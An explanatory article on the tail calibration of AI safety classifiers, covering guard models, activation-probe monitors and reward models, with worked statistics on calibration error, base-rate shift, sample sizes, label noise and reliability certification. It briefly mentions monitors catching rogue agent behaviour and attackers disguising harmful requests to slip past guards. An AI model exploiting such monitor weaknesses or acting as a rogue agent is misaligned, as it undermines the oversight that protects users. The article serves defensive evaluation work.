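# Are AI Safety Classifiers Calibrated at Their Most Confident Predictions?

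## What calibration means for near-certain predictions

A safety classifier is a model that estimates how likely a message, or some other record of an AI system's activity, is to be harmful. AI developers use these classifiers to refuse dangerous requests, monitor running models for misbehavior and score answers during training. The output is usually a number, which people tend to read as a probability. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about one in a thousand of the messages it scores as 99.9% safe should turn out to be harmful.

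The first of three relevant kinds of classifier is the guard model, which labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe so that an application can refuse a request or block an answer. Most guard models are themselves language models. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how these produce a probability. The guard reads the conversation along with a safety policy, then produces the word "safe" or "unsafe". Its probability for each word is the weight it put on that word, rescaled so that the two add up to one. A classifier blocks, flags or escalates a message whose score is above a certain value, called the threshold, and lets other messages through.

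Monitors score a model's activations, reasoning or actions for signs of misuse or misbehavior. One kind that takes little compute is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations as it runs. A score that crosses a monitor's threshold may stop an agent's run, escalate a request or bring in a human (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*).

Reward models learn from human preferences to score answers, usually for training another model. Developers normally don't apply a threshold to the scores. The difference between two answers' scores converts into a probability that people would prefer one to the other, and training pushes the model being trained toward the highest-scoring answers.

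### Calibration, bins and the tail

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it chose. The classifier is calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. It is overconfident at confidence levels where it is right less often than stated, and underconfident where it is right more often. Calibration describes groups of predictions, since a single prediction is either right or wrong. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the simple example of ten predictions at 70% confidence, which are perfectly calibrated if seven are correct.

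Measuring calibration requires a standard for which predictions are correct. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models, so researchers rely instead on labels from human annotators or from another model that applies a written policy. Any claim about calibration is relative to those labels.

To check calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram. Calibrated classifiers lie on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it. The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size:

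ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a guard model scores 1,000,000 messages and gives 900,000 of them a 99.9% probability of being safe. If that probability is right, 900 harmful messages pass. If the true figure is 99%, 9,000 pass. That is ten times as many, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is only 0.9 percentage points, which adds just 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.0081 to ECE. According to Liu and colleagues, people typically regard an ECE of 0.10 as poor calibration. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) makes a similar point about single predictions, noting that a wildly incorrect one may barely change the final score.

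Binning can hide the error further. Liu and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, a common choice, so the top bin runs from 93.3% to 100%. If the guard gives the other 100,000 messages in the example a 94% chance of being safe, and 99% of them are safe, it is underconfident about those messages and still overconfident about the rest. Because both groups are in the same bin, the errors partly cancel, and ECE falls from 0.0081 to 0.0031.

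Tail calibration is calibration among only the most extreme predictions, such as those at 99% or above. A classifier that is perfectly calibrated at every score is also tail calibrated, but one with a small average error may not be. The term comes from weather forecasting, where it has a somewhat different meaning. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define it for outcomes that are quantities, such as rainfall. They ask whether extreme amounts occur as often as the forecast implies, and whether they exceed the threshold for "extreme" by as much as it implies. A label of safe or unsafe has no size, so only the question about frequency applies to classifiers, and "extreme" describes the prediction instead of the outcome. The motive is the same in both fields. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*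 (2026) observes that in many applications the upper tail drives the most consequential decisions.

Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1−p)), are a better measure of differences near certainty than percentages. In log-odds, 50% is 0, 99% is 4.6, 99.9% is 6.9 and 99.99% is 9.2, so each extra nine after 99% adds about 2.3. The guard model's 0.9-point error in the example is therefore a difference of about 2.3 in log-odds, while the 0.9 points from 50% to 50.9% are a difference of only 0.04.

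Few developers publish any of these figures for their main models, let alone for near-certain predictions. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They present the review as an illustration rather than a full survey.

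### Why the log score reacts and the Brier score does not

Two other measures avoid bins. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of harm and y is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. The log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. Lower scores are better, and both measures are "proper", meaning that a classifier gets its best average score by stating the true probability.

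Take the 900,000 messages again, and suppose 1% of them are harmful. The table compares the guard's stated 0.1% with the correct 1%.

| Stated chance of harm | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the guard's claim) | 0.00998 | 0.070 |
| 1% (the truth) | 0.00990 | 0.056 |

The tenfold error worsens the Brier score by less than 1% and the log score by 25%. On average, the Brier score penalizes a wrong probability by (stated − true)², which here is 0.009² = 0.000081. The penalty would be the same for stating 50.9% when the truth is 50%. The log score depends on the ratio of the stated probability to the true one. Each harmful message in the group has a log score of ln(1,000) = 6.9 under the guard's stated probability and ln(100) = 4.6 under the correct one. Harmful messages make up 1% of the group, so this difference adds 0.023 to the average. The guard's higher confidence on the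 harmless messages subtracts 0.009, which leaves a net penalty of 0.014, about 87 times the log score's penalty for the same 0.9-point error in the middle of the scale.

Forecasters of rare events have long argued about which scoring rule to use. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considered an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. The Brier score rates a forecast of zero above a forecast of 1 in 400, even though zero rules out an event that does happen and 1 in 400 is a reasonable attempt at a small probability. Jewson wanted meteorologists to stop using the Brier score. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, take a milder position. They show that under the Brier score a forecast of zero beats any forecast above twice the true probability, and conclude that the choice of score should depend on the use.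 Where overconfidence could put lives at risk, they suggest that the log score is perhaps the right choice. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

Lane warns that this sensitivity lets single data points dominate the log score, which is infinite if the classifier gives zero probability to something that then happens. Some of those points will be labeling mistakes. If annotators in the example wrongly marked 0.9% of the harmless messages as harmful, a perfectly calibrated group would look like the overconfident one. A bad log score in the tail is therefore a reason to reread the failures before concluding that the classifier is miscalibrated.

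A cruder fix is to count confident mistakes. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue that ECE averages over the whole confidence range, while confidently wrong decisions matter especially when a guard is deployed. They therefore also report the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90%. In the running example, that share rises from 0.09% to 0.9%. However, it depends on accuracy as well as calibration, since a calibrated classifier also makes some confident mistakes.

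### Ranking is a separate matter

Developers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every log-odds value would change a score of 99.9% to 96.9% but leave AUROC the same.

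So AUROC does not measure whether 99.9% of the messages scored at 99.9% are actually harmful. Gao adds that it averages over all pairs, uses no threshold and gives no information about how certain the most extreme predictions are. A classifier can easily rank examples well but give poor probabilities. Among the thirteen guards that Lek and colleagues compared, a version of Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe examples best on average, yet Qwen3Guard's ECE was 0.138, against 0.088 for their own LLaDA-Guard, which ranked slightly worse. Conversely, a classifier that gives every message the same score, equal to the overall share of harmful messages, has an ECE of zero but is useless for telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

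### Two tails, two kinds of error

Even when a safety classifier is nearly certain, it can label a harmful case safe, which is a miss, or a harmless case unsafe, which is a false alarm. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) notes that, for monitors, each miss is a potential risk, while too many false alarms trigger needless interventions and overwhelm the people who handle them.

ECE usually groups predictions by confidence in the chosen label, so a message rated 99.9% safe and one rated 99.9% unsafe land in the same bin. Overconfidence about one label can then cancel underconfidence about the other. Grouping by the predicted probability of harm puts the two messages in separate bins.

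This matters in practice because a change in the base rate, the share of harmful cases among all cases the classifier sees, pushes the errors in the two tails in opposite directions.

### What a change of base rate does to a score

Test sets probably contain a much higher share of harmful text than most traffic does. Of the eleven sets that Liu and colleagues list, five are between 44% and 55% harmful and two contain only harmful prompts. Some guards have a similar share built in. LLaDA-Guard, for example, calculates its probability of "unsafe" as if safe and unsafe texts were equally common.

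The correction is simple in odds form. Odds are p/(1−p), so 99% is odds of 99 to 1. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, set it out for medical classifiers, which have the same problem:

odds of harm in deployment = odds of harm on the test set × (base-rate odds in deployment ÷ base-rate odds on the test set)

If a score of 99% harmful is calibrated on a test set where half the messages are harmful, the odds that the message is harmful are 99 to 1. Where only 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, the base-rate odds drop from 1 to 1/999. The corrected odds are then 99/999, or about 0.099, which is a probability of about 9%. The same change in base rate raises the odds for a score of 99% safe to 99 × 999 = 98,901 to 1, a probability of about 99.999% that the message is safe.

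| Share of messages that are harmful | "99% harmful" really means | "99% safe" really means |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 99.999% |

The shift makes the harmful tail badly overconfident and the safe tail underconfident. It lowers the log-odds of harm by 6.9 for every message, so a message would need a score of 99.999% on the test-set scale to have a 99% chance of being harmful in deployment. This failure would barely raise ECE. If 1,000 messages in a million score 99% harmful and only 90 of them are harmful, the gap is 90 percentage points, but the group is only a thousandth of the traffic, so it adds 0.0009 to ECE.

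Ignoring this is the base-rate fallacy, and monitor research has begun to account for it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports what share of a monitor's alerts are correct when 8% of cases are malicious. *StepShield* (2026) works through the example of a language-model judge that catches 95.4% of rogue agent behavior and raises a false alarm on 5.6% of non-rogue behavior. At a rogue rate of 8.1%, about 60% of its alerts are correct. But 8% is still a high base rate. If 1 case in 1,000 were rogue, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make fewer than 2% of the alerts correct.

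All of this assumes that harmful messages in deployment resemble harmful messages in the test set, that the same holds for harmless messages, and that only the mix of the two differs. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) calls this prevalence shift and notes that the correction also needs the class shares of the original data, which for a trained classifier means its training data. Under these conditions the correction follows from Bayes' rule, and *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows on simulated data that it restores near-perfect calibration. It cannot change a score of exactly 0% or 100%, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity by the correction factor leaves them the same.

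The correction assumes that only the mix of harmful and harmless requests has changed, which is doubtful for safety classifiers, particularly on the harmful side. *Regime-Conditional Verification* describes traffic that shifts as usage evolves and adversaries adapt. An attacker who learns to write harmful requests that look harmless changes what the harmful class looks like, which makes the 99.999% in the table far too high.

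### When tail calibration matters

Calibration at the extremes matters whenever someone treats a classifier's score as a literal probability. The clearest example is an operator who skips human review for messages rated above 99.9% safe, expecting to miss 900 harmful messages but possibly missing 9,000. Estimates of expected harm are vulnerable to the same error because they add up the stated probabilities, and most traffic is rated almost certainly safe.

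Less obviously, an overconfident classifier can outweigh a better one when safeguards are combined. Suppose one classifier gives a message a 99.9% chance of being safe and another gives it a 95% chance of being harmful. If both are calibrated for a mix of messages that is half harmful, and their errors are independent within each class, their results can be combined by multiplying the odds that the message is safe. This gives 999 × 1/19, or a 98% chance that it is safe. If the first classifier should have given 99% instead of 99.9%, the combined chance falls to 84%, and the chance of harm is 16% instead of 2%.

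Tail calibration does not matter when an operator sets the threshold only by the share of harmless traffic it flags. Gao describes deployed monitors as working under this kind of false-alarm budget. The operator collects harmless cases, finds the score that only 1% of them exceed, and puts the threshold there. It doesn't matter whether that score is 0.7 or 0.9999, because stretching the scale would move the threshold with it. Flores and colleagues note that when a decision weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm, a classifier needs to be right only about which side of the threshold a case belongs on, and it may be miscalibrated everywhere else. But when a miss would be very harmful, that threshold lies deep in the safe tail.

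A false-alarm budget can also fail when the harmless requests themselves change. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of harmless requests from LMSYS, another such collection. A change in the base rate alone could not cause this increase, because it doesn't affect the scores of harmless messages. The distribution of those scores must have differed between the two collections, whereas the odds correction assumes that it stays the same.

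## How many failures it takes to check a claim of near-certainty

Checking whether a guard model's scores of 99.9% safe are calibrated takes thousands of labeled messages with scores that high, even if the guard makes no mistakes.

Let q be the true error rate among the near-certain predictions. If the cases are independent, the chance that n of them contain no failures is (1−q)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q, a tester needs a clean run long enough that a classifier with that error rate would produce it at most 5% of the time:

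(1 − q)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

| Claim | Error rate to rule out | Clean cases for 95% confidence | Clean cases for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Each nine added to the claimed probability, as in going from 99% to 99.9%, requires about ten times as many cases. Most safety test sets are too small for the second row. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the same arithmetic to eight evaluation suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate of harmful outputs, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out a 0.1% rate. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of giving none on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The shortage is worse for calibration,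 because only predictions in the tail count toward n.

### Zero, one and three failures in 1,000

A run of n cases with no errors still gives an upper limit on the error rate q. The 95% limit is the solution to (1−q)^n = 0.05, which is about 3/n because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1−q) is about −q when q is small. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 1,000 cases with no errors, the limit is 0.3%, which is too high to confirm a claim of 99.9% because that claim implies an error rate of 0.1%.

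The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this to any number of failures. Its upper limit is the highest error rate at which k or fewer failures in n cases would occur at least 5% of the time. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on predictions that guide clinical decisions, gives both limits as percentiles of beta distributions, which most statistics software can calculate. The upper limit is the 95th percentile of Beta(k+1, n−k), and the lower limit is the 5th percentile of Beta(k, n−k+1), or zero if there were no failures. For a two-sided 95% interval, the percentiles are the 97.5th and the 2.5th.

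A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the tester believed about the error rate before the test. If the prior is uniform, so that every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, and the test finds k errors in n predictions, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(k+1, n−k+1). The posterior gives the probability that the claim is true, which a Clopper-Pearson interval does not.

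| Failures in 1,000 | Clopper-Pearson 95% upper limit | Clopper-Pearson two-sided 95% interval | Beta posterior mean | Beta posterior 95% upper limit | Posterior probability that the error rate is below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0 to 0.37% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.20% | 0.47% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 0.06% to 0.87% | 0.40% | 0.77% | 2% |

Three failures in 1,000 is three times what a claim of 99.9% implies, but the two-sided interval still includes 0.1%, and a calibrated guard would fail at least that often about 8% of the time. The last column looks much worse for the guard because a uniform prior puts only a thousandth of its weight on error rates below 0.1%. The choice of prior affects the results, especially when failures are few. Using the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), lowers the upper limit from 0.30% to 0.19% after no failures, and from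 0.77% to 0.70% after three.

Researchers have begun to use these limits for guards. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) calculates a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the share of attacks that a prompted language model misses. It certifies each prompt on examples that were not used to write it. A tester who tries many versions and reports the best one also needs a stricter limit or fresh cases. If 20 versions of a guard each have a 1% error rate and are tested on separate sets of 299 cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one makes no errors.

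### Tenfold and twofold errors

Refuting a false claim can take far fewer cases than confirming a true one. Suppose a guard assigns 99.9% confidence to its predictions, and the tester wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting that figure if it is correct and at least an 80% chance if it is wrong.

If the true figure is 99%, failures are ten times as common as claimed, and 299 cases are enough to test the claim. (The match with the first row of the earlier table is a coincidence.) The tester rejects the claim after two or more failures, which a calibrated guard would produce 4% of the time and the overconfident one 80% of the time. If the true figure is 99.8%, failures are twice as common as claimed, and the test needs about 9,060 cases, 30 times as many. The tester then rejects the claim after 15 or more failures. A calibrated guard would average 9 failures and the overconfident one 18. Chance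 moves such counts by 3 or 4 in either direction, so the two guards are hard to tell apart with fewer cases.

Kaur compares two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the observed result. By that measure, 1,000 cases without an error favor an error rate of 0.1% over one of 1% by about 8,500 to 1, but over one of 0.2% by only 2.7 to 1.

Comparing two classifiers takes more data than checking one, because both error rates are uncertain. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a model with a 1% harm rate from one with a 0.5% rate takes 3,679 prompts per model, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power. The same formula gives about 37,000 per model for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A ranking of guards by accuracy on their most confident predictions is therefore likely to be mostly noise unless the differences are large.

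### Variants of one attack are one unit

All these figures assume independent cases, but developers often build safety test sets from templates, paraphrase one attack many times or sample several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the safe tail contains 3,000 messages, made up of 100 variants of each of 30 templates, and the guard gets all of them right. If every message counts as an independent case, the error rate is below 0.1%. But if the guard always gets a template's variants either all right or all wrong, the test has only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit is 9.5% of templates. Repeated variants can also make a guard look worse than it is. If one template fools the guard, 100 messages fail because of a single weakness.

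Most test sets fall between these extremes. The usual correction divides the number of rows by the design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of rows per family and ρ is the correlation between rows in the same family. In one of Kaur's examples, families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 2,995 rows would carry about as much information as 880 independent cases. Kaur advises against putting that reduced number into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. A model that lets the error rate vary between families is the better option.

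Real failures do cluster. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled several models three times on each prompt. No failures occurred in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, and a few pairs, some of which failed all three times, accounted for most of the failures. Kaur found the same problem in the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. This gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce at least one such response in five samples. Users receive individual responses, however, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

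Resampling whole groups is a practical remedy. The tester draws groups at random with replacement, recalculates the error rate, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from AI agents, resamples its 76 source tasks, keeping all cases derived from a task together. Resampling by group can change the conclusion. *IDEA* (2026) tests a detector for hidden backdoors in agents that operate graphical interfaces, with a target false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The pooled rate was 0.6% to 0.8% for every family of attacks, but the 6,255 pooled test steps included only 1,526 distinct ones, from 427 apps. When the researchers resampled by app, the upper limit for one family rose to 1.21%, above the target.

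The unit to count depends on the test. Kaur treats a hundred attacks by one expert as a single trial if each attack builds on the last. Gao counts tasks instead of rows when certifying alarm thresholds for probes. Betting markets have a similar problem when contracts depend on the same event.

Even when cases are independent, results from them apply only to the kind of traffic they came from. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

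### Bins for very different claims

Reliability diagrams often have a top bin that runs from 90% to 100%. A 90% claim implies one failure in ten, and 29 cases without a failure would be enough to rule out that error rate. Ruling out the error rate implied by a 99.99% claim would take 29,956 such cases. When one bin holds both kinds of prediction, nearly all the failures come from the less confident ones.

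If a bin holds 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence and 1,000 at 99.9%, and both groups are calibrated, it should contain about 51 failures, one of them from the second group. If the second group's true error rate is ten times higher, the total rises to about 60, which is within the normal range of chance variation around 51. If the 99.9% predictions had their own bin, it would show about ten failures instead of the expected one. A calibrated guard would produce ten or more failures there less than once in a million tests.

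Bins of equal width in log-odds solve this problem. With edges at 90%, 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%, each bin covers a tenfold range of predicted error rates. Because that range is still wide, the fairest test compares the number of failures in a bin with the sum of the predicted error probabilities for its cases. For example, 2,000 predictions at 99.2% and 3,000 at 99.8% should produce 16 + 6 = 22 failures. The scores also need enough decimal places, since 99.7% and 99.99% both round to 1.00.

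Some researchers use bins that each hold the same number of cases. The bin edges then depend on where the scores fall, but the top bin can still mix near-certain predictions with less confident ones. If 2% of predictions are above 99.9% and each bin holds a tenth of the data, four fifths of the predictions in the top bin are at or below 99.9%.

### The floor set by wrong labels

Suppose a guard makes 100,000 predictions with 99.9% confidence and is perfectly calibrated, so 99,900 are right and 100 are wrong. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, the bad labels turn 999 correct predictions into apparent failures and hide one of the 100 real failures. The tester counts 999 + 99 = 1,098 failures, an error rate of about 1.1%, and concludes that the guard errs eleven times as often as its confidence implies. Only 9% of the apparent failures are real. A guard that was right 99.99% of the time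 would appear to err 1.01% of the time, so a tester using these labels could barely tell the two guards apart.

If the label error rate r is known, the tester can correct for it. For random errors, the true rate is (a − r)/(1 − 2r), where a is the apparent rate. This gives the correct 0.1% in the example. But if the tester believes r is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the answer is 0.2%, and if the tester believes it is 1.1%, the answer is slightly below zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a more general correction, with separate error rates for each annotator and class, and notes that these rates are usually unknown. It also warns that adjusting a classifier to agree with its annotators can make it less calibrated against the truth. In the example, a developer who trusted the labels would lower correct scores of 99.9% to 98.9%.

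It takes less work to relabel only the 1,098 cases where the guard and the label disagree, instead of all 100,000. This removes the false failures, but it misses any real failure where the label is wrong too, because nobody rechecks those cases. With random label errors, it misses only one failure in 100, but real label errors are often systematic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found mainly systematic mislabeling when people checked labels that an algorithm had flagged in common test sets. If annotators also mislabel 40% of the disguised requests that the guard misclassifies, relabeling the disagreements finds 60 of the 100 failures, and the measured error rate is 0.06% instead of 0.1%. The bias could be larger when the labels come from a language model similar to the guard.

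The tester therefore also needs to relabel a random sample of the agreements. The zero-failure bound applies here too, so to show that fewer than 0.1% of the agreements are failures, the tester has to relabel 2,995 of them and find no failures. Targeted sampling can reduce the work, but the tester still has to relabel some agreements as well as the disagreements.

When a monitor can intervene, even a careful annotator may not know the right label. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned move. If the car brakes and nothing happens, braking may still have been unnecessary. Someone has to work out what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation, and the paper's statistical model leaves out the resulting uncertainty about labels.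 The paper does show that logs need to record whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm. Without that information, a log can support dangerously optimistic claims even if the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Labeling is also difficult when a guard blocks a request, because nobody sees what the requester would have done with the answer.

### Littlewood and Strigini on the limits of testing

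Engineers who certify safety-critical software faced the sample-size problem decades ago. Civil aviation commonly required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that nobody could show that complex software met this requirement until it had been in use for a very long time.

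Their central calculation assumes a tester who starts with no particular belief about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of a failure within the next t₀ hours is therefore one half, however long the test was. For even odds that the system will last another billion hours, the tester must first observe a billion failure-free hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Similarly, for a classifier with a uniform prior on its error rate, a guard that has made 2,995 near-certain predictions without a mistake has about an even chance of making at least one in the next 2,995.

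Strong prior beliefs reduce the testing needed, but Littlewood and Strigini thought this mostly shifted the difficulty to justifying those beliefs. In their example, the requirement is a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. A tester who ends up at 50% must have started at 46%. The test adds only four percentage points, so the case for the system depends on whatever justified the prior.

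They then examined what could justify such a claim. A good track record adds little, because after n successes in n projects the expected chance that the next one succeeds is only (n+1)/(n+2), or 92% after ten. Building several versions of a program helps less than it seems to, since an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the others fail. Proofs apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining these kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the requirements demanded. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing systems so that no software has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time took this approach by never assuming a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

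A claim of 99.9% is modest by these standards, and a developer can collect the 3,000 careful labels needed to check it. The argument matters more for claims of 99.99% and above, and for classifiers that change often. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the fixed program requires another long period without failures. Retraining a guard changes all of its scores at once, so the old version's failure count is even weaker evidence about the new version.

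### Replies that use prior evidence

Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who thought their earlier paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts were about other things, such as whether to trust the procedure that decides if each output is correct, which for a safety classifier is the labeling.

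The most developed reply is conservative Bayesian inference, which tries to use prior evidence without inventing any. An assessor rarely has a whole prior distribution but may be able to defend one statement, such as 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.01%. The method considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the least favorable result. For a clean run of n cases, the confidence that the error rate is at most p is then at least

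θ(1−ε)^n / [θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−p)^n]

where θ is the prior confidence that the error rate is at most ε, and ε is smaller than p. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used this to revisit an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND had calculated that self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they were as safe as human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than humans, Zhao and colleagues need only 69 million miles. With 10% prior confidence, they need 476 million.

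The formula gives the following numbers for a classifier that claims 99.9%, when the prior statement is about an error rate of at most 0.01%:

| Prior confidence that the error rate is at most 0.01% | Clean cases for 95% confidence that it is at most 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Without a prior, the zero-failure bound requires 2,995 tests without a failure, so a strong prior cuts the number of tests by almost three quarters and a weak one nearly doubles it. No amount of testing with this method supports a bound tighter than the 0.01% in the prior statement. The 90% also needs a justification. Zhao and colleagues have in mind relatively simple backup systems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A neural guard offers no such basis, and attackers are looking for its errors. Earlier versions of the guard are probably the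 best source of prior evidence, if they were tested well.

Later work tries to make the prior evidence more realistic. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) counts part of the failure-free operation from an earlier setting, whereas common practice is to count all of it or none. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent and adds a second unknown, the chance that one failure follows another. Both changes suit guards, because their traffic shifts and their test cases come in groups of related cases.

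Doubt about the evidence can matter more than the test result. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe that people can rarely be certain of a reliability claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a classifier's error rate is at most 0.1%, but has no idea how high it would be otherwise. In the worst case, the classifier is always wrong if the expert is mistaken, so the overall chance of error is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. A claim of 99.9% accuracy therefore needs very high confidence in the test as well as a good result.

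### Reading a published calibration result

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compares language models as content moderators and reports enough detail to show how a reader can check a calibration result.

1. **Count the cases in the tail.** Look for the number of predictions at the confidence level in question, separately for "safe" and "unsafe". Three divided by that number is the lowest error rate that a clean result could rule out. Hu uses seven benchmarks with about 200 items each, 1,398 in total. Even if a moderator were nearly certain about every item and always right, the upper limit would be 0.21%. Hu's top bin also runs from 90% to 100%.

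2. **Count the failures.** Compare them with the number that the stated probabilities imply, and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval. If the source gives only a percentage, work back to the count where possible. An error rate of 0.3% could mean three failures in 1,000 or 300 in 100,000, and only the second is strong evidence against a claim of 99.9%.

3. **Look for groups.** Check whether rows share a template, an attack, a source task or a prompt, and whether the interval takes this into account. If it doesn't, recount by group. Hu's intervals come from resampling individual items, which would be too narrow if related items tend to fail together.

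4. **Compare the label errors with the claimed error rate.** Find out who made the labels, who checked them and whether the check included cases where the classifier and the label agreed. Hu had two language models relabel 150 items without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with those labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87, which for evenly balanced labels means that they agreed on about 94% of items. Some of the disagreements are surely the checkers' own mistakes, but 6% is sixty times the error rate that a 99.9% claim allows. Labels of this quality can support Hu's finding that general-purpose models with an average confidence of 94% were right only 74% of the time. They cannot distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

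## Guard models that block prompts and responses

Some applications use a guard model's confidence as well as its verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the paper for an open-weight guard, gives the example of an application that automatically blocks requests flagged with high confidence as seeking help with cyber abuse, but sends requests flagged with lower confidence as seeking regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. This works only if the guard is rarely wrong when its confidence is high. Researchers have tested more than twenty guards and mostly found overconfidence. Their tests rarely separate predictions above 99% from those above 90%, although a few published figures allow conclusions about predictions above 99%.

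### How two tokens become a probability

As described earlier, a guard built on a language model derives its probability from the weights it puts on "safe" and "unsafe". After reading the text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as the possible next token. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The software then takes the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" and ignores the others. Finally, a function called softmax turns the two logits into probabilities:

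P(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

The log-odds of "unsafe" are the difference between the logits of the "unsafe" and "safe" tokens. Increasing this difference by half, from 4.6 to 6.9, raises the probability of "unsafe" from 99% to 99.9% and so cuts the implied error rate to a tenth. An operator can set a threshold anywhere on this scale, but *OpenGuardrails* (2025) points out that this isn't possible with guards that output only text tags and don't expose token probabilities.

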